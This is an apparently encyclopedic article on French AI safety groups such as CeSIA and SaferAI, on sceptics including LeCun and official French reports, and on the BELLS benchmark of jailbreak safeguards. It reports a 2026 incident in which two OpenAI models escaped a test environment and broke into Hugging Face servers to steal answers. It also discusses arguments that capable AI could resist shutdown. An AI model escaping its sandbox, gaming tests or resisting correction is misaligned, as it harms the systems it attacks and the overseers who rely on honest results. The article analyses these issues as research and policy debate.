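# French AI safety campaigners and the national scepticism about catastrophic risk

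## French opinion on AI catastrophe when the campaigns began

Since 2023 a small number of French organisations and scientists have argued that advanced artificial intelligence could cause a catastrophe, meaning mass deaths or a lasting loss of human control over society. The two main organisations are the Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) and Pause IA. CeSIA, a Paris non-profit founded in March 2024, works on research, training and policy. Pause IA, the French association of the international PauseAI movement, wants companies to stop training more capable models until they can show that the models are safe.

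When the campaigners began, France's most famous AI scientist, the government's AI advisers and parliament's science office all thought the danger of an AI catastrophe was remote. Much of what these sceptics wrote in 2023 and 2024 was about the AI systems of the time. They paid less attention to what later systems might do, which was the campaigners' main worry.

### The argument and its arrival in France

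Several companies are trying to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a system that could do any intellectual task a person can do. People who worry about catastrophe see no reason why progress would have to stop at the human level. *ChatGPT, et après ?* (Sabatou, Chaize and Narassiguin, 2024), a report by three French members of parliament that otherwise leans towards the sceptics, quotes Stephen Hawking's 2014 remark that no physical law prevents matter from computing better than a brain does.

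Engineers train a modern AI system on examples and rewards rather than writing out its aims line by line, and training can leave it with aims they did not intend. Such aims are a nuisance in a weak system, but a system more capable than its operators could resist correction, because almost any aim is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off, and easier still with more money, computing power and influence. This argument does not assume that the system is malicious or conscious. The usual example is a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible, which turns everything within reach into paper clips, including what people need to live.

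Misuse is a separate route to disaster. A terrorist group might use an AI system to get the expertise it needs to make a biological weapon or attack a power grid. The system would not need general intelligence or aims of its own to provide that help.

Philosophers use the term existential risk for the worst part of this range. Nick Bostrom defined it in 2002 as the destruction of life on Earth or a drastic and irreversible loss of its potential. Catastrophic risk is broader and includes an engineered pandemic that most people survive. The official replies in France dealt mainly with existential risk, which is the hardest to establish.

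These ideas were not new in 2023, but they gained a new audience that year. The Montreal computer scientist Yoshua Bengio writes in *AI and Catastrophic Risk* that OpenAI's release of ChatGPT and then GPT-4 brought "once-marginal questions" to the media and governments. On 22 March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published an open letter asking laboratories to pause the training of systems more powerful than GPT-4 for six months. More than 1,000 people signed at first, including Bengio and Elon Musk, and by 2024 the count had reached 33,707. At the end of May the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco published a one-sentence statement that ranked the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. Bengio and Geoffrey Hinton both signed it. They had shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Yann LeCun, who did not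 sign. LeCun is French and the country's best-known AI expert, so the warnings reached France together with his rebuttal.

### Sécurité and sûreté

Unclear vocabulary has complicated the French debate from the start. English-speaking researchers use "safety" for keeping an AI system from doing harm through its own faults or misdirected aims, and "security" for protecting it against thieves and attackers. French also has two words, *sécurité* and *sûreté*, but French speakers disagree about which means which.

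CeSIA translates its name as French Center for AI Safety, so its founders use *sécurité* to mean safety. METR, an American organisation that evaluates frontier models (those at or near the highest level of capability), does the same in the French name of its "safety and security" framework, "Sécurité et Sûreté". Canada's government also used the word when it named its AI safety institute the *Institut canadien de la sécurité de l'IA*, according to CIFAR, the research body that runs the institute's science programme.

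ANSSI, the French state's cybersecurity agency, uses *sécurité* in its name to mean defence against attack. When its staff defined the security of AI, they put wrong answers and "hallucinations" under *sûreté de fonctionnement*, an engineering term for dependability, and added the English word "safety" in brackets. ANSSI deals with such failures only where they affect cybersecurity. The think tank Institut Montaigne also uses *sûreté* for safety, writing of "Instituts de Sûreté de l'IA" where Canadians call the same kind of body an institute of *sécurité*.

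Some writers use both *sûreté* and *sécurité*. *Rapport international sur la sûreté de l'IA* (Bengio, 2025), the French summary of the international scientific report that Bengio chaired, has *sûreté* in its title and *sécurité* in the line at the top of the page. In the newsletter *Attachez vos ceintures*, CeSIA's staff praise the *normes de sûreté* of aviation and a few lines later deplore the state of *garanties de sécurité* in AI.

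An official who hears "sécurité de l'IA" may think of hackers when the speaker means a system that nobody can switch off. Below, "safety" and "security" have their English senses, and French names stay in French.

### Yann LeCun's case

LeCun was chief AI scientist at Meta in 2023 and a professor at New York University. His scepticism carried weight because he had already been right once against the majority of his field. TIME's *Yann LeCun* describes how others mocked his ideas about artificial neural networks for decades before those ideas became the basis of the current boom. On 6 December 2023 President Emmanuel Macron made him a knight of the Légion d'honneur. Presidents decorate scientists for their science, so Ralph Losey, in AI Ethics' *Yann LeCun* (2023), read too much into the medal when he took it as a sign that France shared LeCun's view of AI fears.

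Yann LeCun began answering the warnings almost at once. In a conversation with Andrew Ng, founder of the teaching company DeepLearning.AI, he opposed the moratorium and explained why he did not expect language models to grow into AGI (*Ng and LeCun on the 6-Month Pause (Transcript)*). In June 2023, he called a takeover by superintelligent AI "preposterously ridiculous" and the fear that a machine would turn the universe into paper clips "just insane" (*How existential risk became the biggest meme in AI*).

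An argument about what language models lack underlies the abuse. LeCun explained it in person to Sabatou and his fellow rapporteurs when they met him at New York University.

He told them, as Sabatou and colleagues report, that current AI is still very far from having common sense, understanding time and the physical world, planning complex tasks, and acting on its own objectives. Strong AI would need all of these. He saw no obstacle to AGI in the long run, but he did not think the Transformer, the design behind ChatGPT and its rivals, brought it much nearer. His disagreement with Hinton and Bengio was therefore partly about how and when AGI would arrive.

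LeCun likes to support this point with a calculation about data. A large model trains on about 10^13 tokens (fragments of words), which a person would need some 170,000 years to read. A four-year-old has been awake for about 84 million seconds, and LeCun estimates that the optic nerve carries 20 megabytes per second, for a total of about 1.7 × 10^15 bytes. Since a token takes up a few bytes, the child has taken in tens of times as much data as the model, nearly all of it about the physical world. *Highlights from Lex Fridman's interview of Yann LeCun* checks these figures and cites an estimate of the optic nerve's capacity closer to 2 megabytes per second, which would leave the child with only a few times as much data as the model. It also considers the real information content to be orders of magnitude lower. The calculation shows that children learn from a different kind of data, but not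 that text, or text with images and practice added, can never be enough.

LeCun's other main argument, which predates ChatGPT, is about motive. In 2019 he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote in *Scientific American* that people confuse intelligence with the wish to dominate. They argued that humans evolved this wish because they are social animals who competed for rank and mates, whereas machines have no such past and engineers have no reason to build it in. The argument works well against films in which robots rebel out of resentment, but less well against the paper clip machine, which has no wish to dominate either and does its damage while pursuing an ordinary task.

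In late October 2023, LeCun added a charge of self-interest. He accused Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic of "massive corporate lobbying", according to Tech Newsday's *Meta’s chief AI scientist says fear-mongering could do more harm than good* (2023). He argued that if they got the rules they wanted, a few companies would control AI, and that this would be the real catastrophe. He also thought that talk of extinction drew attention away from harms such as the exploitation of workers. Meta, his employer, had its own interest in the matter, because it gave its models away and stood to lose from rules that restricted this. The charge of self-interest also did not apply to Bengio, who worked at a university.

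LeCun was slow to accept that his fellow prizewinners disagreed with him. *Transcript and brief response to Twitter conversation* includes a spring 2023 exchange in which he wrote that neither Bengio nor Hinton gave any significant probability to AI killing everyone. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson replied that Bengio had signed the pause letter and that Hinton had just called the end of humanity "not inconceivable". Both men signed the statement on extinction within weeks.

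He has kept to his position since. Speaking for his new company, AMI Labs, at the VivaTech fair in Paris, he said there is "simply not a path to human-level intelligence" through language models, French Tech Journal reports in *LLM-pilled*. He granted that they were useful, and even superhuman at translation and some coding.

### The Commission de l'IA, March 2024

In September 2023 Élisabeth Borne, then prime minister, announced an Artificial Intelligence Commission to "help make France a country at the forefront of the AI revolution" (quoted by the data centre CASD in *Report « IA : notre ambition pour la France »*). Anne Bouverot, who chaired the board of the École normale supérieure (ENS), and the economist Philippe Aghion of the Collège de France led it. Its members included Arthur Mensch, head of the French model developer Mistral AI, and LeCun, so the Commission's opinion and LeCun's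 are not independent evidence of what French experts thought.

The Commission delivered its report on 13 March 2024. The English version, the French Artificial Intelligence Commission's *AI* (2024), opens with a part titled "Dedemonizing AI, without idealizing it". In one chapter of that part, the members ask whether people should be afraid of AI. They begin their answer with "No" and go on to say, "Today's AI will not lead to the end of humanity." In the executive summary, they contrast this view with the "horror scenarios put forward by some". They compare present fears with the old belief that the speed of trains would blind passengers, though they add that railways did cause serious accidents and that governments had to respond.

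The Commission devotes part of one paragraph to existential risk itself. Its members write that no AI can yet surpass people at every task, let alone threaten humanity. They say the prospect is "still hypothetical", may never come about, and "cannot constitute the alpha and omega of our approach to AI". But they also say it does "call for vigilance", so France should be able to evaluate the most advanced systems and have institutions ready to respond. Many people who quote the Commission as a sceptical authority leave out that last part.

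The word "today's" matters here, because hardly anyone was claiming that the chatbots of early 2024 would end humanity. The campaigners were worried about the chatbots' successors, which the Commission discussed in a separate two-page chapter on whether to prepare for an AI smarter than people. Its members answer yes. They expect machines to overtake humans in more and more areas, gradually and on an uncertain timetable. The possible dangers they describe include manipulated information, workers with no place, and a few companies that hold all the power. They do not discuss whether people could still correct or stop systems that had overtaken them, which is the central question in the argument they had dismissed thirty pages earlier.

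The members were more specific about weapons, writing that generative AI did not seem to make biological or chemical weapons easier to produce than an online search would. They cited a RAND Corporation exercise published in 2024. Their reading of it was reasonable, but the exercise tested the models of the time and provides little evidence about later ones.

The chapter on fear in the Commission's report also shows a small sign of haste. It begins with the spring 2023 statement on human extinction, but the footnote gives the title and date of the Future of Life Institute's pause letter. The letter called for a six-month halt, while the statement called only for recognition of the risk. Pause IA later answered the Commission with a counter-report.

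The Commission's main worry was that France would fall behind the United States and China, and it asked for €5 billion of public investment a year for five years. But it also proposed a World AI Organization that would set binding standards for AI systems and for auditing them.

### The parliamentary science office, November 2024

Two weeks after delivering the report, Aghion and Bouverot presented it to the Office parlementaire d'évaluation des choix scientifiques et technologiques (OPECST), the body through which deputies and senators study science (OPECST, *Audition de Philippe Aghion et Anne Bouverot*, 2024). The Office was already working on its own inquiry and published *ChatGPT, et après ?* at the end of November. Its three rapporteurs came from the National Rally, the Republicans and the Socialist Party, parties that agree on very little. When they presented the text to their colleagues,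 they borrowed Marie Curie's line that nothing is to be feared and everything is to be understood, according to the Assemblée nationale record.

The rapporteurs devoted about twelve of their report's roughly 380 pages to existential risk, far more space than the Commission had given it, under a heading that mentions "scénarios à la Terminator". They concluded that AGI is possible but not at all certain, that the "singularity", in which machines surpass humans in everything, is less likely than AGI, and that existential risk is less likely still ("encore moins probable").

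The ordering is correct if each step requires the one before. If A is AGI, S the singularity and E an existential disaster, then P(E) = P(A) × P(S given A) × P(E given S). No factor can exceed one, so the probability cannot rise from one step to the next, but the final probability need not be small. With illustrative odds of one in two for each of the first two steps and one in five for the last, the result is one in twenty, a risk no government would accept for a nuclear plant. The rapporteurs give no figures. Their sequence also omits catastrophe through misuse, which can happen without a singularity, although they discuss malicious use and cybersecurity a few pages earlier.

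The rapporteurs are also inconsistent about whether to expect AGI. They write on one page that no rational analysis justifies predicting it in the short or medium term, and on the next that the scaling laws, the observation that models improve predictably with more computing power and data, make its arrival "assez probable", fairly likely. At their hearings, Siméon Campos, who represented the non-profit SaferAI, had shown them a projection of computing power up to 2032. Gérard Berry, a computer scientist, had told them that AGI was like the perfect storage of electricity, always promised and never delivered. They were writing in a month when the press was full of reports of what proved to be a temporary stall in progress, and they cite those reports along with Altman's denial.

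Most of the twelve pages describe opinions, which the rapporteurs sort into camps. "Techno-pessimists" believe in existential risk and want a moratorium or the technological enhancement of humans. "Moderate pessimists" think the future is uncertain and want precautions. "Techno-optimists", with LeCun as the example, prefer to deal with tangible, present problems. The rapporteurs praise this last approach for restoring meaning to "l'action politique réaliste".

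The sorting does not work very well. The rapporteurs present Bengio as the leading moderate, but four pages earlier they name him as a signatory of the pause letter, their example of the pessimists' remedy. They concede that his position has a better scientific basis than the pessimists' but fault it for assuming an existential risk, even though he told them he was "agnostic" about AGI.

The pessimists get about five pages, and much of that space is about transhumanism, the movement to improve human nature through technology. The rapporteurs suspect that fear of AI is sometimes a front for it. They draw on Jean-Gabriel Ganascia, a computer scientist who sees a "double discours" among the web giants, which frighten people about AI and then sell them a remedy, such as Musk's brain implants. They also draw on Laurent Alexandre, an entrepreneur and essayist who told them that if AGI arrives,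 humanity will most likely choose to enhance its own brains. They therefore write that nothing justifies embracing transhumanism because of a "très hypothétique risque existentiel". Their suspicion may well be right about Musk, but the motives of a few rich men do not settle whether a very capable system would be controllable. The rapporteurs also report no such motives for Campos or Bengio. They write that Campos was hopeful about AI's short-term benefits and thought it would probably cause his own death.

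Among their recommendations for the coming Paris summit, the rapporteurs put first that participants should give up an approach "exclusivement tournée vers les risques".

### How far the sceptics spoke for France

Across three parties and a government commission, nobody in charge of these official reports thought that the risk of extinction should guide French policy. The reports therefore show a consensus, though it did not extend to French experts as a whole.

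Both inquiries depended on the people their members chose to appoint or to hear. The rapporteurs placed only two French witnesses, Campos and Alexandre, with the pessimists, but some French scientists shared their worry. Lê Nguyên Hoang, a mathematician with a popular YouTube channel, had published *Le Fabuleux Chantier*, a book on how to make AI "robustly beneficial", with the computer scientist El Mahdi El Mhamdi in 2019. In their passages on existential risk, neither the Commission nor the rapporteurs cite a survey of French AI researchers, so it is impossible to tell from these documents how many of LeCun's French colleagues agreed with him.

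The government's record was mixed. Borne's instructions to the Commission were about leadership in AI, and the phrase she chose did not mention catastrophe. But in November 2023, at the first international summit on AI safety, France had signed the Bletchley Declaration, in which governments acknowledged a potential for "serious, even catastrophic, harm" from the most capable models, a stronger statement than anything the Commission wrote four months later.

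Industry opinion is harder to judge. Rakuten France's *Pour une IA à impact positif*, a white paper with a foreword by the company's chief executive, Fabien Versavau, attributes apocalyptic talk to "arguments infondés". This fits the general picture, but it is the view of only one retailer. Mensch's seat on the Commission gave the leading French developer a voice in official advice, but it does not show what French companies in general believed.

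The clearest dissent within the establishment came from Institut Montaigne, a think tank close to business and government. In spring 2023, its *Investir l'IA sûre et digne de confiance* argued that France had the mathematicians, the safety engineers and the experience of building large models to make general-purpose AI safe. In January 2024, two months before the Commission reported, the institute followed this with *Pour une Autorité française de l'IA*, which called for a national authority to evaluate advanced systems. *Renoncer à un encadrement juridique ambitieux de l'intelligence artificielle*, published in Le Monde in 2023, had called for binding European rules on the most capable models. One can favour either measure without believing that AI could cause human extinction, and the Commission itself wanted more evaluation. Sceptics and campaigners disagreed less about testing models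 than about why the testing mattered.

The wider public did not clearly share the sceptics' view. The Commission cited a 2023 poll in which 68% of French respondents wanted a pause in AI development. But few people in France were working on AI safety. When CeSIA's founders announced their centre, they described their courses at ENS and in the MVA master's programme as the first and only accredited AI safety courses in the country. Bouverot, who had co-signed the Commission's "No", chaired the ENS board.

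## CeSIA: independent evaluation and binding limits

The courses at ENS began before CeSIA existed, under EffiSciences, a non-profit that started work in January 2022 to turn French research towards the most pressing problems of the century. Its members chose AI safety, biological risks and climate change. By mid-2023 EffiSciences had about 20 volunteers and four employees, and its AI unit spent most of its time looking for gifted students who might make a career of AI safety.

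### From training camps to a policy centre

Dana, Ségerie and Berthet write in *Introducing EffiSciences AI Safety Unit* that the activity that worked best was a ten-day camp called ML4Good. Two teachers and 16 to 20 trainees stayed in a countryside lodge. The trainees programmed for about seven hours a day at first, working up from the basics to building a Transformer from scratch, and spent the evenings on readings and talks about AI risk. A camp cost about €900 per person. Of the 36 people at the first two camps, 16 became "highly involved" in the field.

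The three organisers admit that other activities did less well. Two hackathons cost about €12,000 and drew 150 students, of whom three stayed. Study groups broke up once participants stopped meeting. The organisers estimated that 43 people were highly engaged in AI safety because of EffiSciences, through internships, policy work or further study, and that their combined time equalled 23 full-time jobs. These figures depend on the organisers' own guesses about what each person would otherwise have done.

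EffiSciences created CeSIA in 2024 and hosted it legally until it could register separately. CeSIA dates its creation to March, but its founders gave May in their appeal on the funding site Manifund. Charbel-Raphaël Segerie (he also spells it Ségerie), who had taught the university seminar, became executive director. Florent Berthet took charge of operations. He had co-founded and run the French branch of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good. Alexandre Variengien, who had worked on the inner mechanisms of language models, led research. Manuel Bimich handled strategy, and Vincent Corruble, an associate professor at Sorbonne University, was part-time scientific director.

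In its launch statement, CeSIA listed eight employees, three freelancers and many volunteers. Its board included Alix Pham of the Simon Institute, Jonathan Claybrough of the European Network for AI Safety and Milo Rignell of the AI company LightOn. Its advisers included Fabien Roger, a researcher at Anthropic, one of the companies CeSIA wants the law to regulate.

The founders planned to spend $338,000 in their first 12 months, including $212,000 on salaries, and had raised $150,000 when they posted their funding appeal. The main funders CeSIA names are Effektiv Spenden, the AI Safety Tactical Opportunities Fund, Longview Philanthropy, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and an unnamed Swedish foundation. The European Commission's Erasmus+ programme paid for some of the camps. No French ministry or AI company is on the list, so CeSIA depends on donors, most of whom already took AI risk seriously,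 rather than on the people it advises or wants to regulate.

Commenting on the appeal, the AI researcher Neel Nanda asked whether such a small group should attempt advocacy, research and training at once. Berthet replied that more than 15 volunteers were helping and that the team could drop whatever did not work. The group has since narrowed its range a little. ML4Good became a separate organisation and now runs eight-day camps. CeSIA has stayed small. In early 2026 Segerie described a team of seven, with separate tracks of work for France, the EU and international agreements.

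### SaferAI

Siméon Campos, whom the parliamentary rapporteurs counted among the pessimists, comes from the same circle. He co-founded EffiSciences, founded SaferAI and advised CeSIA. SaferAI concentrates on how companies manage risk and does not share CeSIA's interest in public opinion. According to his OECD profile, *Siméon Campos*, he is a technical expert for ISO/IEC and CEN-CENELEC, the international and European bodies that write technical standards.

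SaferAI is best known for grading companies. After the Seoul summit of 2024, twelve companies published "frontier safety frameworks", which set out how they would handle catastrophic risks. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) graded all twelve against 65 weighted criteria adapted from risk management in other dangerous industries. A company scores 0% on a criterion that its framework ignores and 100% for exemplary practice. Campos told Semafor that writing the plans down had been a big step for many companies, but that many were still far from what experts consider adequate.

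SaferAI also works for AI companies. Campos (2025) mentioned in *The EU Code of Practice* that SaferAI co-wrote the framework of G42, an AI company in Abu Dhabi. CeSIA asks lawmakers to impose limits, while SaferAI works out in detail what a company would have to do to respect them, sometimes with the company itself.

### Why CeSIA wants binding rules

CeSIA's founders call AI safety, at its root, "a coordination problem". Suppose two companies have each nearly finished a powerful model and could each spend six more months testing it. Both might prefer that they both test. But a company that tests alone may lose customers, investors and staff to its rival, so each releases its model early, whatever its managers believe about the danger. Better testing methods do not remove this pressure, because a company that delays alone can still fall behind. A rule that applies to both companies removes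 it, since neither loses ground to the other by obeying.

This argument is stronger than an accusation of recklessness because it holds even if every chief executive is sincere, and it explains why voluntary promises tend to weaken just when a model becomes valuable. But it assumes that the extra testing is worth having. Someone who agrees with LeCun that language models won't lead to anything near human-level intelligence will see normal competition between two companies, not a coordination problem.

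The present law does not meet CeSIA's standard. Since August 2025 the EU's AI Act has required providers of models with "systemic risks" to assess and reduce those risks. In July 2026 CeSIA objected that the developers "grade their own homework" against thresholds of acceptable risk that they choose themselves. The most capable AI models can be sold in Europe without the third-party certificate that a pressure cooker needs.

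The objection is right about what happens before a model goes on sale, but the law provides for outside checks afterwards. As CeSIA itself explained, the European Commission gained the power on 2 August 2026 to have models evaluated, order corrections and fine providers up to 3% of worldwide revenue. Under the Act, however, these evaluations happen only if an official decides to ask for one. In an open letter of 9 July, CeSIA and six other European organisations urged the Commission to use its new powers. The signatories included Yoshua Bengio and the British computer scientist Stuart Russell.

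In spring 2026 CeSIA set itself the goal of helping to replace voluntary commitments with binding ones within 18 months. It named four elements, which depend on one another. The first is a set of risk thresholds precise enough to test against. The second is evaluation that does not depend on the company's goodwill, since a threshold is of little use if the developer alone decides whether a model has crossed it. The third is a legal duty to report incidents and test results, because evaluators and regulators cannot judge what they are not told about. The fourth is international coordination, without which strict rules in one country might only drive development to another with looser rules.

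CeSIA wants a few practices banned everywhere, with no threshold to negotiate. It calls these red lines and started the Global Call for AI Red Lines, an international appeal of September 2025, to promote them.

The first element is the hardest. Engineers who certify a machine can usually measure how often its parts fail, but nobody has a comparable failure rate for "loss of control", so a numerical limit written into law would be a guess. For this reason, CeSIA lists the technical definition of thresholds as work still to do. According to Segerie, it helped to organise a workshop in London in March 2026 where staff from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and other laboratories compared the thresholds in their own frameworks.

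Independence also has drawbacks, because an outside evaluator usually knows a model less well than its developers and can work only with the access they grant. A legal right of access would help with the second problem but not much with the first.

CeSIA would also benefit from the law it wants. The EU's AI Office has engaged Segerie to evaluate manipulation risks from 2026 to 2028, in a consortium with three other organisations, and compulsory evaluation would create more such work. Officials should know about this interest when they weigh CeSIA's argument, though it does not make the argument wrong, just as Meta's interests did not refute LeCun's.

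### The comparison with banking before 2008

CeSIA introduced its 18-month goal with a story about finance. On 27 August 2005, at the annual meeting of central bankers in Jackson Hole, Raghuram Rajan, then chief economist of the International Monetary Fund, argued that a decade of financial innovation had not made the world safer. He said the new instruments had become so complex that their creators no longer fully understood the risks. Much of the risk had moved to institutions that supervisors were not set up to watch, and whose managers earned more for short-term results than for stability. Lawrence Summers, a former US Treasury Secretary, called the premise "slightly Luddite". Three years later, Lehman Brothers was bankrupt and the insurer AIG needed a rescue.

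CeSIA is more interested in four arrangements that anyone could have seen in 2005 than in Rajan's foresight. Banks used their own statistical models to calculate how much capital they had to hold. They belonged to a voluntary programme in which supervisors could inspect the books but could not order changes. Rating agencies took their fees from the firms whose products they rated. Lobbying had determined which activities the rules covered.

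The first two have close counterparts in AI, where developers choose their own thresholds and many of their commitments are voluntary. The comparison also suits CeSIA's purpose because it doesn't depend on accusing anyone of bad intent or on a theory of machine intelligence. An official who finds talk of superintelligence absurd can still see that a firm should not set its own capital requirement.

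Summers's rudeness to Rajan is not evidence that LeCun is wrong. Eminent people have also rightly dismissed many warnings, and it is easy to pick the one that came true with hindsight. Regulators in 2005 could also look back on earlier banking crises, whereas no AI system has yet caused a catastrophe. CeSIA told the story in an advertisement for three jobs, to readers who mostly agreed with it already, and did not discuss these points.

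The credit rating agencies were separate companies from the banks, but they failed as evaluators because their income came from the firms they graded. An "independent audit" of AI could fail in the same way if the developer chooses and pays the auditor. CeSIA calls for evaluation that does not depend on the companies' goodwill, which takes account of this risk. SaferAI grades companies' frameworks while helping one company to write its own, which is closer to the rating agencies' arrangement.

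### Courses first, then research, then advice

CeSIA's founders describe their method as starting with teaching, which they had done since 2022, then moving to technical research and then to policy. Each stage is meant to make people more willing to listen to them at the next.

The teaching has two parts, the camps and a university course called the Turing Seminar. The course has ten two-hour sessions for students of the MVA master's programme at ENS Paris-Saclay and at ENS Ulm in Paris. It starts with what current systems can do, then covers how AI could cause serious harm, and ends with methods for looking inside a model. The course disappointed its organisers as a way of recruiting people, since five of the roughly 40 students who took the first three courses wanted to go further. Dana and colleagues kept it because teaching at those schools gave them credibility with the universities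 and many MVA students become leading AI researchers.

CeSIA turned the course into a textbook, the *AI Safety Atlas*, with money raised mainly through Ryan Kidd, an Australian organiser of AI safety training. Segerie says it has more than 1,000 student readers worldwide. His claims for the course have grown firmer. In its launch statement, CeSIA called it "the first one in continental Europe since 2022?", but Segerie's 2026 curriculum vitae lists it as the first in the EU, without the question mark.

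The training figures also come from the organisers. Segerie counts more than 20 repeats of the ML4Good camp and writes that hundreds of professionals have moved into AI safety careers through CeSIA and ML4Good. The first two camps averaged 18 people, and 20 camps of that size would have trained 360. If "hundreds" means at least 200, more than half of those people would have had to change careers, unless many of the 200 came through the courses instead. The organisers counted 16 of 36 participants in the first year, using a looser standard.

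The alumni's later jobs are easier to check. ML4Good lists the UK's AI safety institute and the European Commission among their employers, and Segerie adds Mistral. The camps also attract a wider range of people than they used to. *Experience report*, an account of a May 2026 camp on AI governance in Lyon, is by a project manager from India with no background in machine learning, who went to find out whether the arguments about AI risk held up.

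Research comes second in the sequence. CeSIA's founders give an unusual reason for doing it, which is that it can help by "creating new narratives" they can use when discussing AI risks. They also expect it to make their advice practical, since officials can use an existing test more easily than a general warning.

The third stage is advice. CeSIA held a series of round tables, the Turing Dialogues, with guests including the OECD, Mistral AI, Mozilla and the Montreal institute Mila. Three French public bodies also took part, the cybersecurity agency ANSSI, the data protection authority CNIL and the national testing laboratory LNE. CeSIA's staff presented AI risks at the headquarters of many of these organisations. In May 2026, CeSIA worked with the Paris Peace Forum, a well-established French institution, on the *Multi-Stakeholder Consultation on AI Safety & Cybersecurity Public Interest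 Research*, a questionnaire for research funders.

CeSIA does have this kind of access, but a regulator can attend a round table and change nothing afterwards. Segerie makes a stronger claim about the Code of Practice, the EU document that spells out the AI Act's duties for providers of general-purpose models. He writes that CeSIA contributed to all three rounds of drafting and that the final draft included some of its recommendations word for word. This is his own account, and the contract with the AI Office is better evidence that officials value the group's expertise, because it commits those officials to something.

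### BELLS

CeSIA's main technical project is BELLS, a benchmark for chatbot safeguards. Companies often add these separate systems to public chatbots to read the questions or answers and block harmful ones. In *BELLS*, Dorn, Variengien and colleagues (2024) pointed out that there was no widely accepted way to evaluate such safeguards and proposed three kinds of test: one for failures researchers already understood, one for failures new to the safeguard, and one for more complex systems, such as several models working together. CeSIA reported from this early work that every safeguard did badly on at least one set of jailbreaks, which are messages worded to get round a model's rules.

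A year later, Mariaccia, Segerie and Dorn (2025) compared five specialised misuse-detection products with six general-purpose models in *The Bitter Lesson of Misuse Detection*. They simply asked the general models whether a request was harmful. All six scored higher than every specialised product on a measure that combined catching harmful requests with leaving harmless ones alone. GPT-4 scored highest, at 0.926 out of 1. The weakest general model, Mistral Large, scored 0.825 and the best specialised product 0.820, a gap far inside the margin of error. Some of the specialised products missed almost every plainly harmful question.

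The general models often answered questions that they had themselves classified as harmful. The rate reached 30% for Claude 3.7 and more than 50% for Mistral Large, made by France's leading developer.

Mariaccia and colleagues concluded that detecting misuse takes general ability, and they called for independent auditing of safeguards. They acknowledged that they tested only single written messages, not long conversations, and had no access to the safeguards that large companies such as Anthropic run internally. Those internal systems protect the most capable models, so a regulator would want data on them most. The lack of that data is a better practical argument for compulsory access than the scores are.

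The latest version partly overturns the 2025 result. In *BELLS-O*, Waibl, Michalak and Mariaccia (2026) tested 33 systems from 17 developers, with a grant from the UK's AI Security Institute. The best specialised systems matched the best general models on ordinary content moderation, with both catching 93% to 96% of harmful material, and the specialised ones were typically about five times faster. The general models still did better on jailbreaks. The specialised system that caught the most jailbreaks (95%) also flagged 82% of harmless requests that looked like attacks.

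The two versions covered different products, so the scores cannot show whether safeguards improved in a year or the first sample was a poor one. But the new result should reassure anyone who suspected CeSIA of designing research to supply talking points, because one of the people behind the original striking headline helped publish a result that weakened it.

BELLS supports only part of CeSIA's wider case, because it deals with misuse. The benchmark covers three of the four systemic risks named in the EU's Code of Practice: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattacks and harmful manipulation. Waibl and colleagues write that the fourth, loss of control, does not apply to evaluating the kind of safeguards BELLS tests.

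### Showing failures and leaving out theory

BELLS fits the way CeSIA has chosen to present AI risks to officials. The staff generally show failures that someone has already demonstrated and avoid what the founders call "theoretical stuff like the orthogonality thesis". That thesis, which Nick Bostrom named, holds that more or less any level of intelligence can go with more or less any final goal. It is meant to rule out the idea that a machine intelligent enough to be dangerous would also be wise enough not to cause harm.

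The choice makes sense for a French audience. The parliamentary rapporteurs had written at length about superintelligence and transhumanism and came away with a low opinion of the people who discuss them. A recorded failure is hard to dismiss as a Terminator scenario. The staff of ANSSI or LNE deal with faulty systems every day, so they can repeat the test and see why a safeguard that misses a plain request for help with a weapon is a problem, even if they have never read Bostrom.

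But a list of failures does not show that AI could cause a catastrophe unless a theory connects the two. A sceptic can accept every item and answer, as the Commission de l'IA did about railways, that new machines have accidents and governments respond. Campaigners reply that a sufficiently capable system might resist correction, but no test of a chatbot's safeguards can establish that. The theory is also needed to answer LeCun's argument about motive, because the standard reply, that a machine can do harm without wishing to dominate, relies on the orthogonality thesis.

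Evidence of a failure also goes out of date. Once the developer fixes the fault, an official who was impressed by the evidence last year may conclude that the problem has gone. The 2026 results for content moderation could easily lead officials to that conclusion.

CeSIA is open about the theory. In its launch statement, it complains that most people are unaware of "AI's potentially catastrophic risks", the Turing Seminar covers them, and Segerie co-wrote a 2025 paper with "Existential Threats" in its title. An official who looks up the speaker will find all this in minutes, and may then wonder why the presentation left it out.

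Events have since strengthened the method. In July 2026 CeSIA's newsletter reported that two OpenAI models had escaped from a test environment and broken into the servers of the AI platform Hugging Face to steal the answers to the exercises they were working on. The models took a harmful route to an ordinary goal, much like the paper clip machine on a small scale. An official can now recognise this pattern without having read any philosophy, but would still need either the theory or a lot more data to judge whether it will get worse as models improve.

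### The UN submissions and the model treaty

CeSIA's international work follows from the fourth element of its programme. Before holding its first Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva in July 2026, the United Nations invited written submissions from governments, companies, universities and civil society. CeSIA analysed all 1,534 and reported that 73% mentioned safety, more than any other theme, that nine in ten proposed at least one governance measure, and that binding instruments were more popular than voluntary ones, even among companies. It published every submission and supporting quotation in a searchable tool, so anyone can check how CeSIA classified them.

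The 73% figure does not mean that 73% of respondents fear a catastrophe. The submission form offered a choice of seven themes, and "Safe, secure and trustworthy AI" comes first in the list reproduced in CCG and GNI (2026), a joint response from a research centre in Delhi and an international coalition on digital rights. The phrase is broad enough to cover both a biased recruitment tool and an engineered pandemic, and people are more likely to mention a theme if the form lists it.

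The respondents were also not a representative sample of world opinion, though their mix was a welcome change from meetings of rich countries. According to Global Network Initiative's *The UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, more than half of the written suggestions came from Asia and Africa, and civil society sent more than any other kind of participant.

The diplomats who chaired the meeting had different priorities. Their official summary, UN ODET's *UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance*, lists AI's promise for sustainable development first among the emerging agreements, followed by the gaps between countries in computing power, data and skills. Both accounts can be accurate, since one counts submissions written in advance and the other describes two days of discussion. But CeSIA's claim that "safety tops the agenda" is true only of the submissions.

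The preference for binding rules, especially among companies, is more useful to CeSIA's case. It is what we would expect if the coordination argument is right, because a firm that wants to be careful but is afraid to act alone should welcome a rule that also binds its competitors. However, the companies that answered a UN consultation may favour rules more than those that did not.

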